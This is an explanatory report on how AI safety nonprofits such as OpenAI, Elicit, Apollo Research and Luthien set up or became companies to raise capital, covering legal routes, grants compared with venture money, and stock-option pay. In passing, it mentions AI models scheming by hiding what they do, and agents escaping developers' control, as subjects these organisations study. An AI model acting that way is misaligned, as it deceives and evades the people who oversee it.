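# How AI safety nonprofits become, or set up, companies to raise capital

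## What a nonprofit can and cannot raise, and three routes to investors

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Outside the AI companies, much of this work is done by nonprofits, which exist for a stated purpose and have no owners. Since 2019 a handful of these nonprofits have set up companies, sold their research to companies or turned into companies. Their stated reasons overlap, though they differ in emphasis. They wanted more money than donors were likely to give, or wanted it faster, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself.

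AI safety nonprofits do several kinds of research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Epoch AI collects and publishes data on how AI is developing. Apollo Research, a nonprofit project until 2026, looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

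Most AI safety nonprofits have relied on grants, most of which come from a few funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the better-known alternatives, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, about 86 percent of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

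Apollo also relied on gifts early on. It received $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, and later another $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. The same funder recommended both grants. METR has a wider range of funders, including several foundations, pooled funds and individual donors, but it too depends almost entirely on gifts.

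### The nondistribution constraint

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out as profit to owners, directors or staff. Legal scholars call this the nondistribution constraint, a term that *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) traces to a 1980 article by Henry Hansmann. A nonprofit can pay staff reasonable salaries for their work, but not bonuses that amount to a share of the profits.

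Hansmann also proposed the theory of contract failure, which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. Some goods are hard for the person paying to check. A donor to famine relief, or to research on whether an AI system is deceptive, mostly cannot see what the money bought. A manager who could keep whatever was left over would have a reason to skimp. Barring managers from keeping it removes much of that reason, so donors can give with less monitoring. The constraint is therefore part of what makes grants possible, even if it is also a handicap.

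A nonprofit can raise money in several ways, most obviously through gifts. In the United States, where most of the groups discussed here are legally based, gifts to a recognized charity are usually tax-deductible. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carol and a colleague from the grant platform Manifund calculate the benefit for a donor taxed at 37 percent. By giving up $63 of after-tax income, the donor can put $100 into a charity but only $63 into a company, so the charity receives 59 percent more.

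A nonprofit can also charge for what it does. The motoring association AAA, an example Hwang and Lund use, funds its activities with its roadside assistance business, and Manifund mostly supports itself with a 5 percent fee on the donations that pass through it. METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. But it refuses funding from AI companies, the customers with the most obvious interest in its work, because it believes independent funding helps keep its findings accurate. It does accept free use of their models. So for a group whose product is an honest opinion of AI companies, being allowed to charge customers can be less useful than it seems.

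A nonprofit may also borrow, because it repays the lender a fixed sum with interest, which is a business expense rather than a share of the surplus. But a young research group has few assets to pledge and no steady revenue to repay a loan. A nonprofit may also save its surplus and spend it later, though a group funded one grant at a time seldom has much to save.

A charity cannot sell ownership. An investor buys a share in a company because it may one day pay dividends, or because a later buyer will want the share for the same reason. A charity can never pay dividends, and when it closes, its assets must go to its charitable purpose rather than to shareholders. An investor would therefore have no reason to buy a share in one.

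The constraint applies to the charity, but not to every organization it deals with. Although nobody can own shares in a charity, it can own shares in a company and sell things to a company at a fair price. All the arrangements below rely on one or both of these powers.

### Shares, sponsors and public benefit corporations

Equity means ownership shares in a company, which give the holder a claim on its value and usually voting rights. For example, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's commercial arm when OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

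A young company usually sells equity in stages. Its first main sale to investors is the seed round, and the next is the Series A. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant for scientists, raised $9 million in its seed round in 2023.

Each such sale causes dilution, the fall in every existing owner's percentage when the company issues new shares. Suppose a nonprofit owns 30 percent of a company worth $40 million, and investors put in $10 million for new shares. The company is now worth $50 million, the investors own 20 percent of it, and the nonprofit's share has fallen to 24 percent. The nonprofit's stake is still worth $12 million, but its share of the votes has fallen and will fall again at the next round unless the company's charter gives it some special right. This matters less to a nonprofit that mainly wants income than to one that wants to steer the company.

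A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that serves as a project's legal home and receives its grants, so the project doesn't have to be a charity itself. The research organization Rethink Priorities sponsored both Apollo and Epoch in 2023. With a sponsor, a new group doesn't have to wait for the US tax authorities to recognize it as a charity, which can be an obstacle. Luthien, a small group working on safety tools for AI coding agents, was still waiting for its tax-deductible status when it decided to become a company. But because the sponsor is legally the charity, a project that wants to leave has to agree with the sponsor on what it can take with it.

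Finally, a public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one. The name can suggest a charity, but Jens Dammann, a professor of corporate law, points out in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* (2025) that a PBC is under no nondistribution constraint and is still essentially a for-profit corporation. California also uses almost the same name for a type of nonprofit, as the nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui warned in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. All the PBCs discussed here are for-profit and can sell shares like any other company.

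### Three routes

The routes differ in who ends up owning the work and what the nonprofit gets for it. It helps to distinguish the intellectual property (the research and software), the people, and the right to appoint directors.

In route (a), the nonprofit keeps a commercial subsidiary. It starts out owning its research and employing its staff. It then forms a company, moves some or all of the work there, and holds shares in the company, the power to choose its directors, or both. This is an ordinary arrangement. Chan Loui gives the example of a charity that runs a spaghetti factory. The factory pays tax because pasta is unrelated to the charitable purpose, and the remaining profit goes to the charity. Eldar and Ørberg note that US public charities, which have broad support, face few restrictions on controlling a company. Private foundations, which typically depend on one or a few donors,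 face a heavy tax if they hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, with narrow exceptions.

But the spaghetti factory has only one shareholder, and most of the subsidiaries Chan Loui has come across are wholly or almost wholly owned by their parents. Such a subsidiary can earn money for its parent without raising any from investors. To raise capital, the nonprofit has to let outsiders own part of the company, and its own share shrinks as it raises more. Outsiders now own most of OpenAI. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent, Microsoft held 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

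The Foundation nevertheless appoints the company's whole board through a special class of share, separate from its ordinary stock. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who are critics of OpenAI, observe in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board. They mean this as a warning to investors, but it also shows that a nonprofit considering this route can control a company without having a claim on its profits.

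Which of the two matters more depends on why the nonprofit wants a company. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for their income, such as Rolex and Ikea, from companies that it controls so that the business itself serves the mission. They class the original OpenAI as the second kind, and think the 2025 restructuring moved it towards the first. In either case, the nonprofit's wealth is mostly on paper for some time. The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025 and held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

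In route (b), the nonprofit sells its intellectual property to a new company, called a spin-out, and shrinks as most of the people who made that property move to the company. Investors, staff and the nonprofit own the spin-out. Ought (2023), the nonprofit research group where Elicit began, took this route. It ended up with a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume activities if Elicit made money for its investors. Such shares may turn out to be worth a great deal or nothing, and without special voting rights they give the nonprofit little influence over the outcome.

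In route (c), the whole team moves into a successor company. Ownership of the research passes from the nonprofit or its fiscal sponsor to the company, which founders, staff and investors own. The nonprofit is left with money, if anything. An outside firm valued the intellectual property that Apollo Research's new company wanted, and the company paid the nonprofit that sum (Apollo Research, 2026). The nonprofit also has its unspent funds to use for its original mission, though how it will use them is not yet settled. Luthien's company had no research to buy, because the founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to it. That left only the existing grants, which Luthien dealt with funder by funder.

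Selling the work is hard to distinguish from moving the team, since most of Ought's staff also went to the new company. The clearest difference is how the nonprofit is paid. Ought holds shares, so it gains if Elicit does well. A nonprofit that takes cash has its price fixed on the day of the valuation and gains nothing if the company later becomes more valuable, but it can spend the cash at once and keeps the money if the company fails.

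| Organization | Route | Dates | What the nonprofit holds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | (a) Keeps a commercial subsidiary | Nonprofit from 2015; subsidiary in 2019; PBC since October 2025 | 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, a right to more if the share price rises enough, and the power to appoint the board |
| Ought and Elicit | (b) Sells its work and shrinks | Spin-out announced September 2023 | Shares in Elicit |
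| Apollo Research | (c) Team moves to a successor | Sponsored project from 2023; PBC announced January 2026 | The price of the intellectual property, and unspent funds |
| Luthien | (c) Team moves to a successor | Move to a PBC announced early 2026 | No intellectual property; grants settled with each funder |

This table omits several of the best-known companies that work on AI safety because they were for-profit from the start. Anthropic is by far the largest. Conjecture, in London, set out to do alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with venture capital, and Goodfire sells tools for examining what goes on inside AI models. Like Elicit and Apollo now, these companies have investors to satisfy and products to sell. But no charity owned their early research, so nobody had to put a price on it before investors could buy in.

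## What investor money offers that grants do not

A nonprofit that becomes a company gives up tax-deductible gifts and takes on shareholders, so investors need to offer it something that donors don't. *Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026), the Manifund post behind the tax calculation above, makes the fullest recent case that they do. It advises people starting AI safety projects to ask who benefits from the work and whether any of those people can pay. If somebody can, it recommends taking that money and turning to donors only for work that nobody will buy. The post's four arguments about capital are that companies can grow larger than nonprofits, raise money faster, reinvest what they earn and learn from paying users.

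The most substantial reply came from Ben Stewart, who works at Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, but was giving his own views. He agrees that founders should consider a company, but he thinks the post leaves out many of the drawbacks of taking investors' money, and that charitable money for AI safety may soon be abundant. His exchange with Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, is mostly about capital, though it also covers pay and credit.

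### Size

Venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for shares, is a much larger pool than AI safety giving. *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* (Fritjofsson and Sellers, 2026) reports that investors put in $300 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which four AI giants took $188 billion. That left $112 billion for everyone else. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $570 million of AI safety giving in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, with some money counted twice. So companies other than the four giants raised about sixty times as much in that one quarter as donors expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

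Only a very small share of investor money reaches AI safety companies. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market* puts the total at about $369 million across 20 deals in 2024 and $626 million across 25 deals in 2025. New Market Pitch, which sells market research, defines the market broadly. Its *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* includes security platforms and guardrails (filters on what a business's AI system may do), and many of these companies do nothing that a safety nonprofit would recognize as its own work. Five companies raised more than half of the money between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Even on this broad count, investors and donors supplied similar amounts in 2025, and donors expected to give about three times as much in 2026.

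Individual grants have also caught up with investment rounds in size. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, needed several funders to reach a little over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that in 2026 the funder approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. None of these three nonprofits had to give up shares. The same source reports that Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much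 as in all of 2025.

New groups can now get start-up grants about as large as a seed round. Through Project Tailwind, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, Coefficient Giving offers $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization and run it for 18 to 36 months. Elicit's $9 million seed round is near the middle of that range.

Much more charitable money may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff could hold about $370 billion in charitable assets once the two companies go public. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to about $37 billion. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, accepted a figure of about $40 billion in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, but said he had "basically no idea" how much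 of it would come through his organization. Most of it may go to causes other than AI safety, but 5 percent of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, more than the bulletin's expected total for 2026.

Stewart finds it odd to predict this much charitable money and then conclude that founders should seek investor money instead. Carol N and Austin reply that money may not be the limit. They expect funding to grow a hundredfold and doubt that the number of trusted grantmakers can keep up. Coefficient agrees that staff time is its main constraint. But venture capital needs staff too. Stewart roughly estimates that venture firms invest $4 million to $8 million per employee per year and that Coefficient gives $5.9 million per employee. If he is right, venture firms handle more money mainly because they employ far more people, and philanthropy could in principle also hire more.

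Investors and grantmakers may also both run short of groups to fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which introduces a new grant fund, describes organizations and founders as the scarce resource. This supports starting new organizations in general more than it supports starting companies. The size advantage of investor money looks strongest for a group whose product has buyers well outside AI safety, because ordinary investors will then back it. A group without such buyers is mostly choosing between two pools of money that were about equally large in 2025.

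### Speed

Donor-funded groups typically go three to twelve months between fundraising rounds, according to Carol N and Austin. Chen complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder asks why another isn't paying and the applicant waits weeks or months. He has seen this while raising money for two of his own projects. He says startup investors, by contrast, compete to get into a funding round and try to beat each other on price and speed.

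That describes a round that investors already want to join. A founder investors don't want can wait as long as any grant applicant, and Chen gives no figures for how long safety companies take to raise money. Grantmakers have also become faster, at least for some applicants. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, 12 days after their first conversation. The training organization BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and about four weeks for grants of up to $200,000.

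Few applicants have a Fields Medal, and a research team costs more than $200,000. Applicants who need larger grants and lack that kind of standing can still wait a long time. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint funding by several donors, closed its first round to applicants on August 23, 2026 and had published no results by November 1. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's administrators admitted to delays in 2026 and to passing over some applications that their own evaluators had recommended. Chen's complaint still seems fair for a group that needs a few million dollars and isn't already a favourite of Coefficient.

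Investor money is also less restricted. In a conference talk, Manifund (2025) listed restrictions and slowness among the usual drawbacks of grants. A donor may pay for one project and refuse to pay for the next. Investors in a young company usually fund the whole company, so its managers can drop one plan and start another without asking for a new grant, if the board agrees.

### Reinvested revenue

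A more important point for growth, from the same talk, is that funders base grants on what the work will cost, not what it is worth. A nonprofit that does something very valuable for $1 million gets $1 million and has nothing left to expand with. A company that does something worth $3 million to its customers may be able to charge $2 million and spend the profit on growth.

Suppose a company spends $5 million a year, gets back $1.20 for each dollar within the year, and spends all of it again. After five years it is spending about $12.4 million a year without having raised more money. If it gets back only 80 cents for each dollar, its budget falls to about $1.6 million over the same period. Young companies usually earn less than they spend, and investors cover the gap in the hope that the companies will later earn more than they spend.

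A company's growth comes from revenue, and selling shares only funds the years before there is enough of it. A nonprofit with paying customers can also reinvest its revenue, as Manifund does with its fees, but it can't sell shares to cover early losses.

Carol N and Austin also describe a slower form of compounding, in which founders who get rich fund the next generation of projects, as Moskovitz has done with his Facebook fortune. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an earlier essay from the consultancy AE Studio, adds that successful companies would leave behind experienced teams and technically skilled investors. These gains benefit the field more than the nonprofit that gave up its research, unless that nonprofit kept some shares. The funding also depends on the newly rich founders choosing to give.

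Stewart's main objection is that this kind of growth may increase a company's profit rather than the good it does. A few companies earn most of the profits, and he thinks the good done by different projects is probably very unequal too. Founders usually have to be obsessed with either profit or doing good to come near the top in it, and the choices that maximize profit will rarely do the most good. He therefore expects most successful organizations to do well at one and only moderately at the other. A company that makes a lot of money but does little good doesn't interest him, and he suggests that one that does a lot of good but makes little money might have been better off as a nonprofit.

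He allows for exceptions and says he would like to see data. His argument is weaker for groups that need only moderate revenue, because a company can cover its costs without being one of the most profitable in the world. But investors who need a few huge successes may not be satisfied with moderate revenue, so a company's choice of investors matters.

### Feedback from paying users

A grantmaker has to guess whether a project will help people in the future, and may not revisit the guess for a year. A customer who finds a product useless stops paying, perhaps within days. Carol N and Austin think this keeps companies in touch with reality in a way that donor-funded groups often aren't. They don't treat revenue as proof that a company is doing good, and give addictive products as a counterexample.

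Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, thinks the signal is much worse than that. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, she argues that nonprofits adjust their work slightly to suit funders, but funders usually want to improve the world too, while customers mostly want their own lives to get better straight away. She recommends trying a nonprofit first.

How far she is right depends on who the customer is. A test for dangerous abilities in AI models does little good if no AI company uses it, so for a group that makes such tests, a sale is evidence that the work will have some effect, though not that the test would catch a dangerous model. For research that anyone can read for free, there may be no sale to learn from. Carol N and Austin themselves list research for publication as a better fit for nonprofits, along with watchdogs that monitor AI companies.

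Investor money does not provide this feedback by itself. Carol N and Austin concede that a company with investors but no revenue relies on the trust of venture capitalists instead of grantmakers. Until it has customers, investors judge it on its promise, much as grantmakers judge an applicant.

### A tenfold chance against a 59 percent tax advantage

Carol N and Austin compare the tax deduction with the possibility of growth. For the same after-tax cost, a donor taxed at 37 percent can give a charity 59 percent more than they could invest in a company (1/(1 − 0.37) − 1). They weigh this advantage against a company's extra 10 percent chance of growing tenfold.

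If the company's size without tenfold growth is 1, the nonprofit's is 1.59. With a 10 percent chance of tenfold growth, the company's expected size (the average over all outcomes, weighted by their chances) is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, which is larger than the nonprofit's. If the chance of tenfold growth is *p*, the company's expected size is 1 + 9*p*, which exceeds 1.59 when *p* is above about 6.5 percent.

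The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the result depends on several assumptions that are easy to vary:

- **No company fails.** In the sum, a company that doesn't grow tenfold stays at size 1. If it has a 31 percent chance of closing instead, the expected size falls from 1.9 to 1.59 and the advantage is gone.
- **Size equals impact.** The tenth research team may add less than the first. If impact grows only with the square root of size, a tenfold larger company does about 3.2 times as much good, and the nonprofit's 59 percent advantage in size is worth only about 26 percent in impact. The break-even chance then rises from 6.5 to about 12 percent.
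- **Investors' demands cost nothing.** If serving investors and customers diverts more than about a sixth of the company's work away from its mission, the nonprofit does better.
- **The nonprofit doesn't grow.** Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity on a grant of $68 million over three years. If a nonprofit has even a 5 percent chance of growing tenfold, the company needs about 14.5 percent to match it.
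- **Donors pay the top rate.** For a donor taxed at 24 percent the deduction is worth about 32 percent, and the break-even chance drops to 3.5 percent. Money already inside a foundation gets no second deduction when the foundation passes it on, so for a group funded mostly by foundations the tax advantage may be close to nothing.

The last of these helps the company, and the other four help the nonprofit. An investor, unlike a donor, gets shares in return and may be willing to put in far more than anyone would give away. The comparison leaves this out by treating the company's funder as a donor. The difference also favours the company, but it is why investors make demands.

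The calculation shows that tax alone is a poor reason to stay a nonprofit if there is a realistic chance of very large growth. It can't show how large that chance is for a typical AI safety group. The chance could easily be below 6.5 percent for a group that publishes research and above that for one that sells software.

### How long the money lasts

Without revenue, investor money lasts no longer than a grant of the same size, although it is sometimes described as more durable. An organization that spends $5 million a year and raises a $10 million seed round can operate for two years, as it could with a two-year grant of $10 million. What happens after that depends on sales, as the following table shows for constant spending.

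| Revenue | Cash left after year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 | After year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $0 | | |
| $1 million, then stuck at $2 million | $6 million | $3 million | $0 | |
| $1 million, rising by $1 million a year | $6 million | $3 million | $1 million | $0, but revenue covers costs from year 5 |

Only the third organization no longer needs to raise money, and it has none to spare. In practice, a venture-funded company rarely holds its spending constant, because its investors want it to hire and grow. It spends the seed money faster and then sells more shares, usually after reaching a milestone such as a level of sales. If raising the next round takes six months, a company with two years of cash has about 18 months to reach that milestone. If the company stops growing, investors stop funding it, even if the research is going well.

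A nonprofit has to keep raising money too, but its funders can renew a grant because they think the work is good, even if the nonprofit has not grown. It can also lose one funder and keep the rest. Having several funders gives less protection in AI safety, because Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the giving that the bulletin lists for 2025. A group that raises $5 million a year from the same mix of funders would have $1.4 million a year left if Coefficient withdrew.

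Grants can also end for reasons unrelated to the recipient. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The fund ended too, and related causes lost hundreds of millions of dollars that people had expected it to give. A group with two years of cash in the bank would have had time to adjust, whether the money came from investors or from donors who had paid in advance.

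Smaller failures are more common. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have appeared. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in 2026.

Moving from donors to investors may not spread the risk much. The safety grants expected over the next few years depend on what Anthropic and OpenAI shares are worth, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If those shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give, and investors would probably be losing enthusiasm for AI companies in general at the same time. Revenue from customers who need the product regardless would hold up better. Investor money therefore provides longer-lasting support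 mainly to companies that eventually cover their costs from sales.

### Investors who say they care about safety

Some investors say they want to make AI safer as well as make money, and Carol N and Austin advise founders to look for them. These investors differ in whose money they invest, which largely determines their obligations.

Fifty Years, Juniper Ventures and Lionheart Ventures are venture firms, which mostly invest other people's money, take a fee and a share of the gains, and are supposed to return the rest within about ten years. The Safe AI Fund (SAIF) is an early-stage venture fund that also offers mentorship, according to the *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations. Halcyon consists of Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that makes grants, and Halcyon Ventures, a venture fund. Halcyon typically invests up to $5 million in a company, which would fund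 the organization in the example above for one year. SAIF and Halcyon Futures also back the Alignment Project, a £27 million research grant programme announced by UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute.

Some investors have no outside backers to repay. Macroscopic Ventures belongs to a Swiss nonprofit that planned to give away up to $100 million in 2026 and also invests in companies in its areas of interest. Metaplanet invests the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both can accept a return that is low or takes 20 years. Coefficient gives away any shares it gets from investing in AI companies, so that it has no financial interest in them.

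A venture firm has much less freedom, however sincere its partners are. If it raises $50 million and hopes to triple it, a common aim, it has to return $150 million. If it owns 15 percent of each company when it sells, those companies must together be worth $1 billion. Most startups return little, so nearly all of that value has to come from one or two of them, and the firm needs to believe that every company it backs could be one of those. A safety company that earns a steady $5 million a year but never grows might be very useful, but it is a poor investment for this fund.

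Even investors with social aims tend to ask about business first. Kellogg Insight's *What Impact Investors Want from Companies with a Cause* (2026) advises founders to make the business case before explaining the values behind the company. Founders who need money will focus on whatever their investors care about, so AE Studio says in its essay that it hopes to build a community of investors with longer horizons.

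Safety-minded investors also have the most influence at the beginning, when a company needs a few million dollars. Later rounds are often too large for them. Menlo Ventures, a general venture firm, led Goodfire's $50 million round, and the other investors included Anthropic, which makes the kind of models Goodfire studies. Each new round dilutes existing shareholders, so a founder who picks early investors for their views can't be sure those investors will still have many votes a few years later.

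## Shares as pay for staff

Most young companies give shares to their staff, partly because they can't afford high salaries yet and partly to give them a reason to want the company to grow. Carol N and Austin count this as one advantage of a company over a nonprofit. They think that offering shares, together with having more freedom to pay market rates without scrutiny, lets a company hire different and arguably better people.

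### How a grant of options works

Startups usually give staff options rather than shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, called the strike price. US companies normally set the strike price at the estimated value of an ordinary share on the day of the grant, so the option is worth exercising only if the share price rises. Employees earn their options gradually, which is called vesting. On a common four-year schedule, a quarter of the grant vests after 12 months and the rest vests in monthly instalments, so an employee who leaves in the first year gets nothing.

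To turn options into money, an employee has to exercise them, by paying the strike price to receive the shares, and then sell the shares. Employees usually have to wait to sell until an exit, when another company buys the startup or it lists on a stock exchange. The largest private companies sometimes let staff sell earlier. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) describes one such sale, of roughly $6 billion.

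Suppose an engineer joins a company valued at $50 million, with 10 million shares worth $5 each, and receives a 0.5 percent grant of 50,000 options with a strike price of $5. The company later raises $20 million by selling 2.5 million new shares at $8, and then $50 million by selling another 3.125 million at $16. New investors get 20 percent of the company each time, so the engineer's 0.5 percent falls to 0.4 percent and then to 0.32 percent. The engineer is better off despite this dilution, because each share is now worth more than three times the strike price.

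After four years all the options have vested. If the company fails, they are worthless, and the engineer doesn't exercise them. If it sells for $1 billion, each share brings $64, and the engineer makes $59 on each of 50,000 options, or $2.95 million.

In a $150 million sale, dividing the price equally among all shares would bring $9.60 a share and give the engineer a gain of $230,000. But investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them take their money back first if that is worth more than their percentage. The last investors would take back $50 million instead of the $30 million that their 20 percent would bring. That leaves $100 million for the other 12.5 million shares, or $8 each, and reduces the engineer's gain to $150,000.

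Now suppose the company pays a salary of $225,000 and a nonprofit would have paid $300,000. Before tax, the four years compare as follows.

| Outcome | Gain on options | Total from the company | Total from the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | $0 | $900,000 | $1.2 million |
| It sells for $150 million | $150,000 | $1.05 million | $1.2 million |
| It sells for $1 billion | $2.95 million | $3.85 million | $1.2 million |

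If the company has a 70 percent chance of failure, a 25 percent chance of the modest sale and a 5 percent chance of the large one, the options are worth $185,000 on average. That is less than the $300,000 in salary the engineer gave up, and the nonprofit pays better in 95 cases out of 100. The engineer would break even on average if the chance of the large sale were about 9 percent. These chances are made up, and an engineer who believes in the company may well put the chance of a large sale higher.

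Stock options are much more attractive to recruits when the share price is already expected to rise soon. Victor reports in *OpenAI's New Weapon in Talent War With Google* that OpenAI's recruiters urged Google researchers to join while the company still priced their stock at a $27 billion valuation, ahead of an upcoming share sale at more than $80 billion. Few safety startups can promise recruits a similar gain.

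### What a US charity may pay

A charity has no shares to give, but it can pay high salaries. The law sets no fixed dollar limit but requires pay to be reasonable, which means roughly what similar employers pay for similar work. According to the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption*, the agency presumes that pay is reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approve it in advance, rely on data about comparable jobs and record their reasons at the time. This procedure mainly concerns executives and others with substantial influence over the charity. A charity that doesn't follow it can still show that its pay is reasonable. Excessive pay can lead to penalty taxes.

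A charity can use pay at a for-profit company as evidence that its own pay is reasonable, according to a lawyer interviewed for Super Lawyers' *Determining Reasonable Compensation for a Nonprofit Job*. The pay-data firm ERI gives similar advice. So a safety nonprofit that competes with AI companies for engineers can point to what those companies pay. Ben Stewart, the Longview grantmaker, adds that what counts as reasonable should rise with the size of the charity, and cites the Gates Foundation's chief executive, who earns $1.7 million a year.

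A charity can also pay bonuses if total pay stays reasonable. A fixed bonus for good performance is fairly easy to defend, but a percentage of the charity's revenue looks more like a share of the profits. The tax authority has found it hard to separate the two. When it issued temporary rules on excessive pay in 2001, it delayed its guidance on revenue-sharing to study the issue further, according to Reed Smith (2001).

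Charities also have to report the pay of certain officers, directors, key employees and the highest-paid staff on their annual tax return, Form 990, as the Maryland Attorney General notes, and anyone can read it. Private companies don't publish such a list. This is probably much of what Carol N and Austin mean by scrutiny.

Although OpenAI began as a nonprofit that couldn't issue shares, it offered its early staff shares in other organizations. According to the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, in February 2016 it was paying its founding team $275,000 a year plus some stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Sam Altman then ran. New hires got $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or Elon Musk's SpaceX. A performance review could cut the bonus to nothing or raise it well above the target.

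Even so, other employers paid more. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and another was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Musk acknowledged in his draft of the launch announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer".

### Pay in 2025 and 2026

METR is probably near the top of what safety nonprofits pay. METR's *Careers* page calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". The ranges it advertised are high:

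- $250,000 to $450,000 in December 2025, in METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, and the same again in March 2026, in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, with the possibility of much more for exceptional people
- $286,000 to $503,000 in another 2026 posting, METR's *Member of Technical Staff*
- $328,000 to $579,000 for a security engineer, in METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, which was online in August 2026

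Other nonprofits may pay much less. An undated job posting by the Center for AI Safety, probably several years old, offered a research engineer $140,000 to $200,000.

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). That is 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year they went public, according to NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*. Employees also receive high salaries, and some researchers and engineers received one-time bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech. A few very large grants can raise an average, so a typical OpenAI engineer may get much less than $1.5 million in stock. Even so, METR can at most match AI companies' salaries, but not their stock.

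A small safety company can't match them either. Four years of OpenAI's average stock pay comes to $6 million. For the engineer in the example to make that much, the company would have to sell for nearly $2 billion. Options may still help such a company compete with other startups for staff, or recruit people who expect it to become very large.

Paying staff in new shares also dilutes existing owners, including a nonprofit parent. OpenAI's stock pay equalled 46.2 percent of its revenue, against an average of about 6 percent at the 18 companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Its employees now hold about 25 percent of the company, nearly as much as the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

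### Pay as a reason for becoming a company

When OpenAI announced its commercial arm, it gave recruitment as one of its reasons. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, attracting and keeping talented people, and AI supercomputers. The new structure would let it raise investment and "attract employees with startup-like equity". When it restructured in 2025, OpenAI again mentioned both capital and talent in its account of its structure.

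At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's leaders emphasized the need for capital more than staff pay. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying a charity to enrich themselves. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman testified that the founders concluded in 2017 that they needed hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for computing power, and that being a nonprofit was holding them back. Altman said a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

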